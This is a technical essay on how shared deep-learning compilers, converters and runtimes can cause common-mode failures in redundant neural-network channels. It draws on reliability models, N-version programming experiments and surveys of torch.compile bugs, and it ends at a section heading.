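# Deep Learning Compilers, Quantization and Inference Runtimes as Sources of Common-Mode Failure

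## The software between a trained model and its output

A trained neural network consists of learned numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them with an input. Engineers build and train networks in a framework, a programming library such as PyTorch or TensorFlow that supplies ready-made layers. Other programs then turn the trained network into instructions for a particular chip. The toolchain is all of this software, from the framework to the code that runs on the chip. A deployment path is one toolchain, with specific versions and settings, on one type of hardware.

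Toolchains grew long because the variety of chips increased. Frameworks at first relied on chip makers' libraries of hand-tuned routines, but *The Deep Learning Compiler* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2020) explains that those libraries usually lagged behind the new kinds of network researchers were inventing. Compilers written specially for neural networks, such as TVM, Google's XLA and Meta's Glow, addressed this problem. They read a model from any of several frameworks and generate code for many chips.

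Designers of critical systems often install two networks to do one job, hoping that one will catch what the other misses. If both networks pass through the same toolchain, a single bug there can affect both. Safety analyses can easily omit this risk. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), written for a working group that included Airbus, Thales and Renault, acknowledges that turning a model into software and hardware raises concerns but leaves the question out of scope.

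### One classifier, from framework to chip

A very small image classifier might accept a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and return ten scores, one for each kind of object it can recognize, with the highest score giving its prediction. A convolution slides sixteen small filters over the image and produces sixteen grids of 16 by 16 numbers. Each number is a sum of 27 products (nine pixels times three colours) plus a constant. Batch normalization rescales each grid using a mean and a spread stored during training. A rectifier then replaces negative numbers with zero. An averaging step reduces each grid of 256 numbers to one, and a matrix multiplication turns the sixteen averages into ten scores.

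In PyTorch this classifier is Python code, which might contain branches and loops. The first tool captures a graph from it, with operations as nodes and arrays of numbers as the edges between them. PyTorch's export function does this by following the code on a sample input, and it also records the conditions under which the same graph holds for other inputs. The export discards the Python, so where a branch depends on a value already known at export time, PyTorch keeps only the side that the sample took, and it unrolls loops over such values into a straight sequence. The documentation gives the example of a model that multiplies its two inputs together when it receives two, and adds the first to itself when it receives only one. When PyTorch exports that model with one input, the graph contains the addition but not the multiplication. The graph has to match the original code on every input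 that meets the recorded conditions, but it may not match on other inputs.

The next step is export to an interchange format, usually ONNX, which describes a graph in terms that many tools can read. Frameworks define their operations differently, so a converter has to map each one to a standard equivalent. *Deep Learning Compilers* (Wen, Wang and Jiao, 2026) describes how tools also break compound operations such as batch normalization into simpler additions and multiplications at about this point. The converter can rename and regroup operations, but it has to preserve every parameter, including the filter size, the treatment of pixels at the image's edge, and the tiny constant that batch normalization adds to avoid dividing by zero. Getting that constant slightly wrong would shift every score a little without raising an error.

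The compiler or runtime then rewrites the graph. ONNX Runtime, a widely used engine for running ONNX files, has three levels of rewriting, all on by default. Its documentation describes the basic level as "semantics-preserving". Typical rewrites delete operations whose results are never used, or compute a repeated expression only once. Others use algebraic identities. If a model transposes two matrices and then multiplies them, a compiler can multiply the originals in the opposite order and transpose the result, because AᵀBᵀ = (BA)ᵀ.

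For the classifier, the most useful rewrite folds batch normalization into the convolution. Write one filter's output as y = w·x + b, where x is the patch of image, w the 27 weights and b the constant. Batch normalization then computes z = γ(y − μ)/s + β, where μ and s are the stored mean and spread and γ and β are learned. Substituting the first formula into the second gives

z = (γ/s)w·x + γ(b − μ)/s + β.

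This is another convolution, with weights γw/s and a new constant. The compiler computes both once, ahead of time, and deletes the normalization step. The function is unchanged in real-number arithmetic, which is all a rewriter has to preserve. On a chip, the new weights are themselves rounded, so the last digits of z will usually differ.

Operator fusion reduces memory traffic. Without it, the chip computes the whole convolution, writes 4,096 numbers to memory, and reads them back to apply the rectifier. Fused code computes each number and applies the rectifier before writing the result to memory. When Wen and colleagues compared ordinary PyTorch with its compiler on one NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU), a chain of simple element-by-element operations ran 8.21 times faster with the compiler and needed 83% less extra memory. Fusion can eliminate any intermediate array that no other part of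 the graph needs.

Lowering turns the graph into loops and the loops into machine code. The compiler cuts loops into tiles that fit fast memory, changes their order, and lets several arrays occupy the same memory at different times. Each change is safe only under certain conditions. Reordering a loop is unsafe when one iteration depends on an earlier one, as Li and colleagues note. If the compiler misjudges how long an array is needed, one layer will overwrite numbers that another has yet to read. Many tools also quantize the model at this stage, storing its numbers in fewer bits with some loss of precision. Some compilers choose tile sizes by automatic search, and XLA times the most promising candidates on a real device, so two builds of the same model may contain different loops.

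Using two different neural-network compilers does not guarantee redundancy at this stage, because they can share code. Most pass their output to LLVM, a general-purpose compiler framework that ordinary programming languages also use. For convolutions and matrix multiplications, the heaviest arithmetic, many toolchains call a kernel library such as NVIDIA's cuDNN or cuBLAS, because compiler-generated code is often slower than the chip maker's own routines. In the GPU test by Wen and colleagues, compiling an attention block (the main component of language models) brought no speed-up, because already tuned kernels took up nearly all of the running time with or without the compiler. The library may choose any algorithm that suits the array sizes and the chip, but every output must still be the sum of the right products.

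Last, a runtime loads the compiled model, reserves memory and starts the kernels. It may run independent operations in any order or in parallel, and may group several images into a batch. It must not start an operation before its inputs are ready, and must give each caller the scores for that caller's image. Some runtimes also rewrite the graph. ONNX Runtime can do this just before inference, or offline, in which case it saves the optimized graph to disk. If it does so just before inference, updating the runtime can change the graph that runs even though the model file stays the same.

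### Why two correct paths give different numbers

Nearly every step above changes the order in which a chip adds numbers up, and with floating-point numbers the order matters. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article by an AI company, gives an example with three numbers:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits, about sixteen in the 64-bit format. Near 10²⁰, the numbers this format can represent are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ changes nothing, and the subtraction then gives zero. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that the grouping can affect the result.

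The example is extreme, but milder cases occur in any long sum. Thinking Machines shuffled and summed a list of eight numbers ten thousand times and got 102 different totals. The list held four values and their negatives, so the exact total is zero. In the classifier, each average adds 256 numbers. One chip might add them in sequence, while a second adds sixteen groups of sixteen and then combines the subtotals. Both methods are correct, but their results will often differ in the last digits.

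*Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2024) reports that shuffling lists of a million random 64-bit numbers changed their sums by two or three parts in 10¹⁵. Neural networks mostly use 32-bit or smaller numbers, which keep about seven digits at best, so their differences are larger. In the comparison by Wen and colleagues, which used 32-bit numbers and five small test networks, the largest gap between compiled and uncompiled outputs for each network ranged from 0.00000024 for the attention block to 0.000055 for a block of two convolutions with batch normalization, the one most like the classifier here. They checked a sample of inputs on a single GPU, and they note that this does not prove the compiler correct.

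Results can differ between runs on the same path as well as between paths. Some GPU routines let the processor's cores add in their subtotals in whatever order they finish, so the same program can return a different answer each time. Shanmugavelu and colleagues saw the same effect on an ordinary CPU, where ten runs of a parallel sum gave five distinct totals and ten runs with a forced order gave one. They warn that this variation can be serious in networks that rely heavily on parallel sums, such as graph networks. But Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU a thousand times and got identical bits every time, and found that a language model normally produces its output without any order-dependent routines. The same is probably true of a classifier made of convolutions and matrix multiplications, so on a fixed path with a fixed batch size it should usually give exactly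 the same output for the same input.

That guarantee no longer holds if the path changes, and a different batch size can be enough to change it. Thinking Machines multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows, and the two results for that row differed by as much as 1,669. The difference was so large because the test values ran from −1,000 to 1,000, so the sum contained products of up to a million that largely cancelled one another. Differences are seldom this large in trained networks, but they have the same cause. With a small batch, the library may split each sum across several cores to keep them busy, which changes the order of addition.

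Two paths can therefore give different outputs without either being wrong. When they disagree in the fifth decimal place, both may have computed the network correctly, and neither is a reference for judging the other. The gap usually has no practical effect, but it can change the predicted class when the classifier's top two scores are closer together than the gap. One path may then output "dog" and the other "cat", and both are legitimate results because the network scored the two classes almost equally.

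Harmless differences make harmful ones harder to find. CP2K, a program for simulating molecules, has tests that allow an error of only 10⁻¹⁴ in quantities such as energy. In the experiment by Shanmugavelu and colleagues, shuffling ten thousand numbers could change their sum by more than that, so a correct program might fail such a test. Widening the tolerance to stop these false alarms can let small real errors pass. Ideally, a tester would check whether any permitted order of operations could have produced the observed output, but nobody can try all the orders, so in practice people set a tolerance and argue about its size.

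### A compiler bug and a flipped bit

Apart from rounding errors, a toolchain can compute the wrong thing. A hypothetical bug could arise from a real rewrite that Li and colleagues describe, in which Glow replaces a general averaging operation with a pooling operation. The rewrite is valid when the data has four dimensions and the average runs over the last two, but the right two dimensions depend on the layout. Some tools store an array of images as image, grid, row, column, and others as image, row, column, grid. Averaging each grid means averaging over the last two dimensions only in the first layout.

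If a compiler applied the swap without checking the layout, and the classifier used the second layout, the compiled code would average over columns and grids and return one number for each row of the image. There are 16 rows, and the next layer expects 16 numbers, so no check on array sizes would fail. The classifier would still return ten plausible scores, but they would have little to do with the picture. If the network had 32 grids instead of 16, the sizes would clash and the compiler would stop with an error.

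This is a miscompilation, meaning that the compiled program does not compute what its source specified. It causes a silent error, which is a wrong output with no crash or warning. The trigger, or the combination of conditions that sets off the fault, is an operation, a layout and a coincidence of sizes.

If a stray particle flips one bit of one weight in a device's memory, that device gives a wrong answer, perhaps until it reloads its weights, but an identical device beside it still works correctly. Engineers have good defences against random hardware faults like this, including error-correcting memory and a second copy of the hardware, but these do not protect against the pooling bug. A car, camera or server that repeats the calculation gets the same wrong scores, as does every other device running the same compiled model.

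Safety engineers call the pooling bug a systematic fault. *Systematic fault* (2015), an entry in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines the term as a fault "that appears whenever particular conditions of use are encountered". A fault is the cause of a failure, in which the system stops doing its job, so a systematic fault can lie dormant for years until its trigger occurs. The IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure* entry, which reprints a technical report from the International Organization for Standardization, puts the probability of a systematic failure at 1 once its conditions are met. Fixing the fault requires changing the design, the software or the process that produced it, so replacing the chip does not help.

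### Two channels that share a toolchain

The IEC defines redundancy as providing more than one means of performing a function. Each means is a channel. According to Electropedia's *channel* (2014) entry, a channel stops being separate where its output joins the others'. Channels are not necessarily independent before that point.

A car might have a two-channel pedestrian detector. Two teams design different networks and train them on different images. Each network runs on its own accelerator, a chip built for neural-network arithmetic. The car brakes if either channel reports a pedestrian, so it misses someone only if both channels do. But both networks go through the same converter and compiler, and the two accelerators are the same type. A flipped bit in the first accelerator leaves the second channel working, but a systematic fault in the compiler may make both channels fail.

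Between their separate training runs and the final decision to brake, the two channels still share:

- the converter, with its mapping from the framework's operations to ONNX;
- the compiler, including its rewriting rules, its memory planning and the LLVM code underneath;
- the quantizer and its settings, if the car's engineers use one;
- the kernel library that carries out the convolutions and matrix multiplications;
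- the runtime and the driver that connects it to the chip;
- the accelerator's own design, which can contain systematic faults just as software can.

In a common-cause failure, a single cause makes several items fail that people would otherwise have treated as independent. Electropedia's entry *common cause failures* (2015) adds that the possibility of such failures makes redundancy less effective. The usual remedy is diversity, which means building the redundant parts from different designs or resources. The two teams in the example diversified their networks but nothing in the list above. Toolchain diversity would mean giving each channel a different converter, compiler or library as well.

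Electropedia has defined "common-mode failure" in two ways. Its 2014 entry, *common mode failure*, requires items to fail in the same way and from a single cause. Its 2024 entry, *common mode failures*, requires only that they fail in the same way. The older, narrower definition is more useful for redundant networks because it singles out the case in which one toolchain bug makes both channels err in the same way.

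Channels that share a tool will not necessarily fail together, because the fault has to be triggered in both. Suppose both networks use the layout that exposes the pooling bug. The first network ends in sixteen grids with sixteen rows each, so the bug goes unnoticed. The second ends in 256 grids with twenty rows each, so the compiler stops with an error, and an engineer finds the bug before the car leaves the factory. The difference between the networks helped here, but only by accident. A fault in the library's routine for a very common convolution would be worse, because both networks probably call that routine dozens of times per image.

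Even when one fault reaches both channels, the result depends on how each network responds to it. If the first network starts detecting pedestrians everywhere and the second detects none, the failure is common-cause, and a monitor comparing the two channels would detect the disagreement at once. If both report an empty road while someone is crossing, the failure is common-mode. The monitor detects no disagreement, and the car does not brake.

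## How a shared fault changes the odds of joint failure

If each channel of the pedestrian detector misses one pedestrian in a thousand, and the channels fail independently, both will miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. Much of the appeal of redundancy rests on calculations like this. *When does "Diversity" in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) gives a similar example. Three versions of a program that each fail once in a hundred demands would, if they failed independently, make a system that fails once in a million, and it takes little testing to show that a program fails only once in a hundred. Independence means that one channel's failure doesn't change the probability that the other fails. Two results from the 1980s explain why software rarely meets that condition, even when the developers share only the specification.

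### Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagine the whole population of programs that developers might have written to one specification. In the notation that later authors use:

- x is one possible input, and X is the next input to arrive in operation, which is random;
- Q(x) is the probability that the next input is x;
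- θ(x), the difficulty of x, is the probability that a program picked at random from the population fails on x;
- E[θ(X)] is the average difficulty, weighting each input by Q(x), and therefore the failure rate of a randomly picked program;
- Var[θ(X)] is the variance of the difficulty, a measure of how much it differs from one input to another.

Pick two programs separately. On a given input x, each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that might arrive gives

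P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²] = (E[θ(X)])² + Var[θ(X)].

The first term on the right is the product of the individual failure probabilities. The second term is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that can occur is equally difficult.

Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two similar coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one set of conditions and 0.6 under another, and the two sets are equally likely. Each coin therefore lands tails half the time overall. Both land tails with probability 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 found by multiplying their overall probabilities, although neither coin affects the other.

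The gap can be far larger for software, because most inputs are easy and a few are hard. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) work through a toy case in *Modelling software design diversity* with five inputs and four possible programs. All four programs handle the input that arrives 99% of the time, and a randomly picked program fails on each of the others with probability between 0.1 and 0.7. Averaged over all inputs, it fails with probability 0.0058. If two programs failed independently, they would fail together with probability 0.0000336, but the true probability is 0.0037, about 110 times higher. When the first program fails, the input must be one of the rare hard ones, so the second fails with probability 0.64.

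A low failure rate does not imply that programs fail independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, programs fail on average on two in ten thousand inputs, and no input causes more than a tenth of them to fail. A majority vote of five such programs fails about a hundred times less often than one program. If the programs failed independently, it would fail more than a hundred thousand times less often. Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen programs, whereas five would be enough with independent failures.

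### Different methods, different difficulties

Eckhardt and Lee assume that one process produces both programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two come from different methods, A and B, such as different programming languages or different testing regimes. Each method has its own difficulty function. θA(x) is the probability that a program made by method A fails on x, and θB(x) is the same for method B. The joint failure probability becomes

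P(both fail) = E[θA(X)]·E[θB(X)] + Cov[θA(X), θB(X)].

Cov, the covariance, is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. If A failed only on night-time images and B only on daytime ones, the covariance would exactly cancel the first term, and A and B would never fail together, however often each failed.

Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system. Littlewood and Miller calculated the covariance from two sets of experimental data. It was positive in the first and negative in the second, but the second came from a rather contrived experiment in which researchers had planted the errors. Littlewood and colleagues do think it reasonable to expect two methods to have somewhat different difficulty functions. In that case, if the methods are equally good, a pair of programs made by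 different methods will on average fail together less often than a pair made by one method. If one method is much worse than the other, two programs made by the better method may be the safer pair.

Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023), in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, apply the model to neural networks. They warn against confusing independent development with diverse design, since two teams working apart may still make the same choices. They point out that most of these choices in deep learning result from the network's architecture, training data and optimization method rather than from explicit decisions. The toolchain belongs on this list too, because it also affects which inputs a finished network gets wrong.

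### Adding the toolchain

Littlewood and colleagues count compiler defects among design faults, so the same mathematics covers a toolchain bug. Two networks that pass through one compiler are not separate picks from a population, as Eckhardt and Lee require, but treating the compiler as part of the method that produces both channels gets around this. A bug in it then creates a group of inputs on which any network built that way is likely to fail. Let s be the chance that an input triggers the shared fault in both channels. Let gA and gB be the chances that channels A and B then fail, and pA and pB their chances of failing on all other inputs. Then

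P(both fail) = (1 − s)·pA·pB + s·gA·gB.

In the pedestrian example, p = 0.001 for both channels. If one input in 100,000 triggers the fault (s = 0.00001) and each channel then fails nine times in ten (g = 0.9), the first term is almost exactly 0.000001 and the second is 0.00001 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0000081. The total is about 9.1 joint failures per million inputs, compared with 1 per million if the channels failed independently.

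The bug is much harder to see in either channel alone, because it raises each channel's failure rate only from 1,000 per million to about 1,009, which an ordinary accuracy test would probably not distinguish from chance. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the inputs have two levels of difficulty, 0.001 and 0.9. The variance in difficulty is s(1 − s)(g − p)², or about 8.1 per million, and accounts for nearly 90% of the joint failures.

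How much this matters depends on how good the networks are. With s and g unchanged, the joint failures per million inputs are:

| Each channel's ordinary failure rate | If independent | With the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 108 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 9.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 8.1 |

Two mediocre detectors are more likely to fail together because of their own errors than because of a compiler fault. When both detectors are very good, the shared fault accounts for nearly all the risk of joint failure, and further training cannot push the joint rate below s·gA·gB.

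One of the formula's assumptions is that the channels fail independently on every input that does not trigger the fault. Eckhardt and Lee's result makes that doubtful, since both networks will probably do poorly on a pedestrian in dark clothes at night. If ordinary difficulty alone makes channel B fail on one in ten of the inputs that channel A fails on, the pair already fails together 100 times per million. The compiler bug still adds eight joint failures per million, but that is an increase of 8% rather than ninefold.

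It also treats the channels as independent once the fault takes effect. When g is 0.9 this hardly matters, because the chance that both fail is at most 0.9 instead of 0.81. When g is 0.1, the chance that both fail could be as high as 0.1, ten times the 0.01 that independence gives, or it could be lower than 0.01.

Finally, the definition of s assumes that inputs are separate draws. A camera sends many nearly identical images in a row, so a fault that one image triggers may persist for as long as the pedestrian is in view. Salako and Strigini allow a single "demand" to be a whole sequence of inputs, and for a car the sensible unit would be one encounter with a pedestrian. Some faults do not depend on the image at all. The pooling bug described earlier would spoil every image that an affected network processed, so s is 1 if the network is affected and 0 if it is not. Even modest testing should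 find a bug of that kind, so the dangerous faults are those that take effect only on rare inputs.

### Two networks may not trigger the same bug

As the pooling example showed, one bug can affect two networks differently, and s counts only the inputs on which the fault takes effect in both. The trigger may be an operator or array size that only one network uses. A fault in a routine for 8-bit integers cannot affect a network that computes only in 16-bit floating point. Even where both networks call the faulty routine, the trigger may be an unusually large intermediate value, which a glaring headlight could produce in one network but not the other because their weights differ.

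Suppose toolchain faults in total still affect each channel on one input in 100,000, but only a tenth of them, by frequency, are shared. Then s is 0.000001, and the shared term falls to 0.81 per million. The other nine tenths affect one channel at a time and raise its ordinary failure rate from 0.001 to about 0.001008, which barely changes the product. The total is about 1.8 joint failures per million inputs, nearly double the figure under independence but a fifth of the figure when both channels shared every fault.

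The overlap therefore determines whether separate toolchains are worth having. Salako and Strigini note that something common to two developments can make each version less likely to fail, but more likely to fail if the other does. A widely used compiler, for example, may have fewer bugs than a less mature one. If moving channel B to the less mature compiler doubled its failure rate to 0.002 and removed every shared fault, the joint rate would be 2 per million, which is well below 9.1 per million but slightly above 1.8.

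### What the system does with two wrong answers

So far, a joint failure has meant that both channels are wrong. Whether anyone is hurt also depends on how the system combines their outputs. Littlewood and colleagues take as their standard case the either-channel design, in which each channel can order the safe action on its own. Their example is a nuclear plant's protection system, where either of two computers can shut down the reactor. The pedestrian detector works the same way, so if both channels miss a pedestrian, the car does not brake. This design tolerates a miss by one channel, but it also makes the car brake for false alarms from either.

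A comparator design goes to a safe state, or signals for help, when the two outputs differ. Let d be the chance that the two wrong answers in a joint failure are the same. The undetected failure rate is d times the joint failure rate. For a classifier with ten classes and wrong answers scattered at random, d would be one ninth, and about one of the 9.1 joint failures per million inputs would go undetected. The comparator would also stop the system about 2,000 times per million inputs because only one channel had failed.

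A shared toolchain fault is unlikely to cause random errors. If a bug overwrote all the scores with zeros, many programs would return the first class in the list for both networks, and the comparator would find perfect agreement. With a yes-or-no output, two channels that both miss a pedestrian give the same wrong answer, so d is 1 and the comparator does no better than the either-channel design. It can catch more errors if the channels also report where the pedestrian is. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) cites character recognition experiments from the 1990s, which also found that the value of diverse networks depends on whether their failures are identical as well as on whether they coincide.

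Detecting a failure also helps only if the system can then reach a safe state, which a train can do by stopping but an aircraft in flight cannot. Eckhardt and Lee count detected and undetected failures alike because a system doing a critical job may have no safe state.

A third channel on the same toolchain would not help. On inputs that trigger the fault, each channel fails with probability 0.9, and a majority of the three fails with probability 0.97. Eckhardt and Lee showed that when more than half the population of versions fails on an input, adding voters makes a wrong result more likely.

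### Experiments with many versions of one program

In 1986 Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each working alone from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 test cases and then ran on a million random inputs. The versions were individually reliable, with an average failure rate of 0.0007 and a highest rate of 0.009, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level.

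Majority voting among groups of three versions still reduced the average failure rate to 0.00004, about one-seventeenth of the rate for single versions. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, the average for groups of three would have been about 0.0000015. Littlewood and colleagues add that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

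Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of this technique (N-version programming), and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that 200 tests were too few, and that its programmers had followed no disciplined process and would have removed most of the faults if they had. They also pointed to their own study, in which six teams wrote a program in six languages. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

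Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the 200 cases were only an entry check, since the students had already tested their own programs, and that the UCLA studies that published failure rates had much higher ones. Their main objection was that the UCLA group had counted identical faults rather than failures on the same input, and had never tested for independence. Voting compares outputs, so programs that fail on the same input matter even if their faults differ. Some of the coinciding failures in Knight and Leveson's own experiment came from seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the programs. A later NASA experiment, with 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to UCLA's, tested for independence and also found dependence.

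Knight and Leveson were clearly right on the narrow question of independence, but the dispute has tended to obscure how much the data support redundancy. In the NASA experiment, groups of three programs failed 30 times less often than single programs (0.0002 against 0.006).

Cost long confined N-version programming mostly to safety-critical work, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), but language models have made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems that write and test code autonomously. They combined five such systems, 23 underlying models and three programming languages to get 69 configurations. They then ran the 48 programs that passed an entry check like the original one on a million random inputs.

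At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs. About 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently, and the excess is 29 standard deviations. Most of the failures came from one geometric mistake. Two conditions in the specification depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is much larger than the smallest circle containing them when the points lie nearly in a line. Changing the language or the coding system did not remove the mistake. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different coding systems in which both failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

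Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, and 68% of the groups never failed. The drop in the average slightly overstates the benefit of voting, because one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the 387. The other 47 programs average about 173. No group failed more than 419 times, which is also the number of joint failures within each language (Python, Rust and Pascal) taken alone. Probably the same 419 inputs expose the circle mistake in every program that has it. Voting suppressed the errors peculiar to one program, including nearly all of those 10,469, but it could not correct the circle mistake when two of the three programs shared it. A compiler bug shared by two of three channels would limit the benefit of voting in the same way.

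The parallel ends there, because both experiments measured mistakes that programmers or coding agents shared when reading the same specification. In the 2026 experiment, programs in three languages with different compilers still failed together, so the compilers were not the cause.

### Numbers the theory cannot supply

Neither model provides values of s or g for a real toolchain. Littlewood and colleagues consider θ(x) unlikely to be measurable in practice even for ordinary software, because estimating it for a single input would take many independently written programs. For a toolchain, s is harder to estimate than g, because an engineer must know a fault's trigger to calculate how often it occurs, and anyone who knows the trigger will normally fix the fault. The important value of s is the one for undiscovered bugs. An engineer can measure g for a known bug by running each network with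 the bug present and counting the failures, but the result may not apply to a different bug or network.

Testing the finished pair avoids the need for either number, but it takes many test inputs. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate no worse than 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,600 inputs without a failure, and the number of inputs rises in proportion as the target rate falls. Showing that two channels fail together no more than once in a million inputs would take about 4.6 million representative inputs with known correct answers and no joint failures. They also recommend, as a precaution, treating a program as new after each fix, which for a toolchain would mean restarting the count with every compiler update. For the far lower failure rates that life-critical systems require, Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification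 of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence.

The values of 0.00001 and 0.9 used here are therefore only illustrations. Bug reports can show which toolchain faults exist and which operators and number formats they involve, but they seldom include how many inputs passed through the faulty code before one triggered the fault.

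## Surveys of reported bugs in compilers, converters and runtimes

Most open-source toolchains have a public issue tracker, usually on GitHub, where users report problems and developers discuss and fix them. Since about 2021, researchers have searched these trackers for bugs in neural-network compilers and related tools. They typically collect issues with a certain label or keyword and keep only the closed ones, which are more likely to record what went wrong. They read each issue, discard those that do not describe a real bug, and classify the rest by symptom, cause and faulty component. They must do this by hand because many reports to compiler projects result from wrong settings or a user's misunderstanding, as Huang, Shen and colleagues explain in *False-Positive Bug Reports in Deep Learning Compilers*.

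### The first compiler studies

Du, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Common Bugs in Deep Learning Compilers*, read 2,717 closed reports on five compilers: TVM, Glow, nGraph, PlaidML and Tensor Comprehensions. About a quarter of the reports, some 670, described actual bugs, and most of the rest were questions or feature requests. Depending on the compiler, 35% to 48% of the bugs caused a crash or an error message, and 5.6% to 19.4% gave a wrong output. The wrong-output category includes misleading log messages and graphs that the compiler failed to optimize, as well as wrong predictions, so fewer bugs than this will have silently corrupted a model's answers.

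Shen and colleagues, also in 2021, studied 603 bugs in TVM, Glow and nGraph. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 151 of the 575 bugs whose symptoms Shen's team counted, about 26%, led to incorrect outputs. For the same three compilers, Du and colleagues found 11.4%, 15.8% and 7.4%. The difference probably comes from what each study counted as a bug. Shen's team began with code changes that had fixed bugs, while Du's began with users' reports. Many of the bugs in Du's sample were failed builds, failed installations or errors in the documentation, which enlarge the total without adding wrong outputs.

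Shen and colleagues also recorded where in the compiler each bug occurred. *Fuzzing Deep Learning Compilers with HirGen* (2022) cites their finding that 44.92% of the bugs were in high-level optimization, where the compiler rewrites the graph.

Du and colleagues attributed 36 bugs to software outside the compilers, namely the frameworks that export models, the operating system, libraries, and general-purpose tools such as LLVM. Only four of the 36 caused wrong outputs, but two different neural-network compilers could share such a fault.

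### Wrong outputs from torch.compile

More recent work concentrates on torch.compile, the compiler built into PyTorch. Its front end, TorchDynamo, captures a graph from the Python code while the program runs. Its back end, TorchInductor, optimizes the graph and generates code. A general-purpose compiler (GCC or Clang) then turns this code into machine instructions for a CPU, and the Triton compiler does so for a GPU.

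Li, Li and colleagues looked only for bugs that make a compiled model return wrong outputs without any error or warning. They collected closed issues from April 2023 to April 2025 that contained the term "torch.compile" and filtered them in six steps:

| Issues kept at each step | Number left |
|---|---|
| All closed issues that mention torch.compile | 2,542 |
| Excluding feature requests and requests for help | 1,961 |
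| Only bugs in torch.compile itself | 1,582 |
| Only wrong outputs | 253 |
| Only bugs that the developers confirmed | 160 |
| Excluding duplicates | 126 |
| Only bugs with a clear root cause | 116 |

About one bug issue in six (253 of 1,582) concerned wrong outputs. The developers did not confirm 93 of these, either because they considered the behaviour normal or because they closed the issue without a fix. Some of the 93 may have been legitimate rounding differences and others real errors that nobody pursued.

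Wrong outputs make up a much larger share of the issues that PyTorch's developers label high-priority. Of the 296 such issues in the year to April 2025, 138 concerned torch.compile, and 57 of those reported wrong outputs, one fewer than reported crashes. Wrong outputs from torch.compile thus made up 19.2% of all high-priority PyTorch issues. They accounted for 41% of high-priority torch.compile issues, compared with 16% of ordinary bug issues. The two samples cover different periods, but the difference probably reflects how serious developers consider wrong outputs more than how often they occur.

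Li, Li and colleagues give the example of a torch.compile bug that stopped OLMo, a large language model, from converging during training. The issue they cite is titled "OLMo in-loop evals change with torch.compile() in 2.7.0", which refers only to a change in test scores measured during training. Either way, the example involves one model in one project, so it doesn't show two models failing together.

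They sorted the 116 bugs by the part of the compiler at fault:

- Forty-four (37.9%) arose when the compiler translated an operation into simpler operations or into low-level code. In one, the generated C++ for a mathematical function left out a special case and used a less accurate formula.
- Thirty-nine (33.6%) concerned memory. In 25 of these, the compiler mishandled an operation that overwrites an array in place, usually because it had lost track of which variables referred to the same numbers. The other 14 were conflicts over memory layout, and in eight of them the compiler changed a layout without checking that the next operation or the device could accept it, much like the hypothetical pooling bug.
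- Twenty-three (19.8%) occurred while the front end was building or reusing a graph. One model should have returned the numbers 2 to 7 in six successive calls. It returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, because the compiler had reused an outdated graph.
- The remaining ten included five wrong settings, three errors of numerical precision and two bugs in Triton.

For redundant networks, the triggers matter more than these categories. Many of the triggers are unusual, such as an optional parameter with a non-default value, an empty array, or an in-place change to an overlapping slice. Two conventional image classifiers might use none of them. But a few triggers involve very common operations. An ordinary two-dimensional convolution triggered two of the layout bugs, and one faulty GCC setting could affect a matrix multiplication followed by a softmax (the step that turns scores into probabilities) when the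 numbers were large.

Some of the 116 bugs may also take effect only on rare inputs, which makes them hard to find by testing. Of the 23 that arose in generating low-level code, 13 needed extreme inputs, such as very large arrays or values, to a numerically sensitive function. The classification groups large arrays with large values, so it is unknown how many bugs depend on the values alone.

### The front end and the converter

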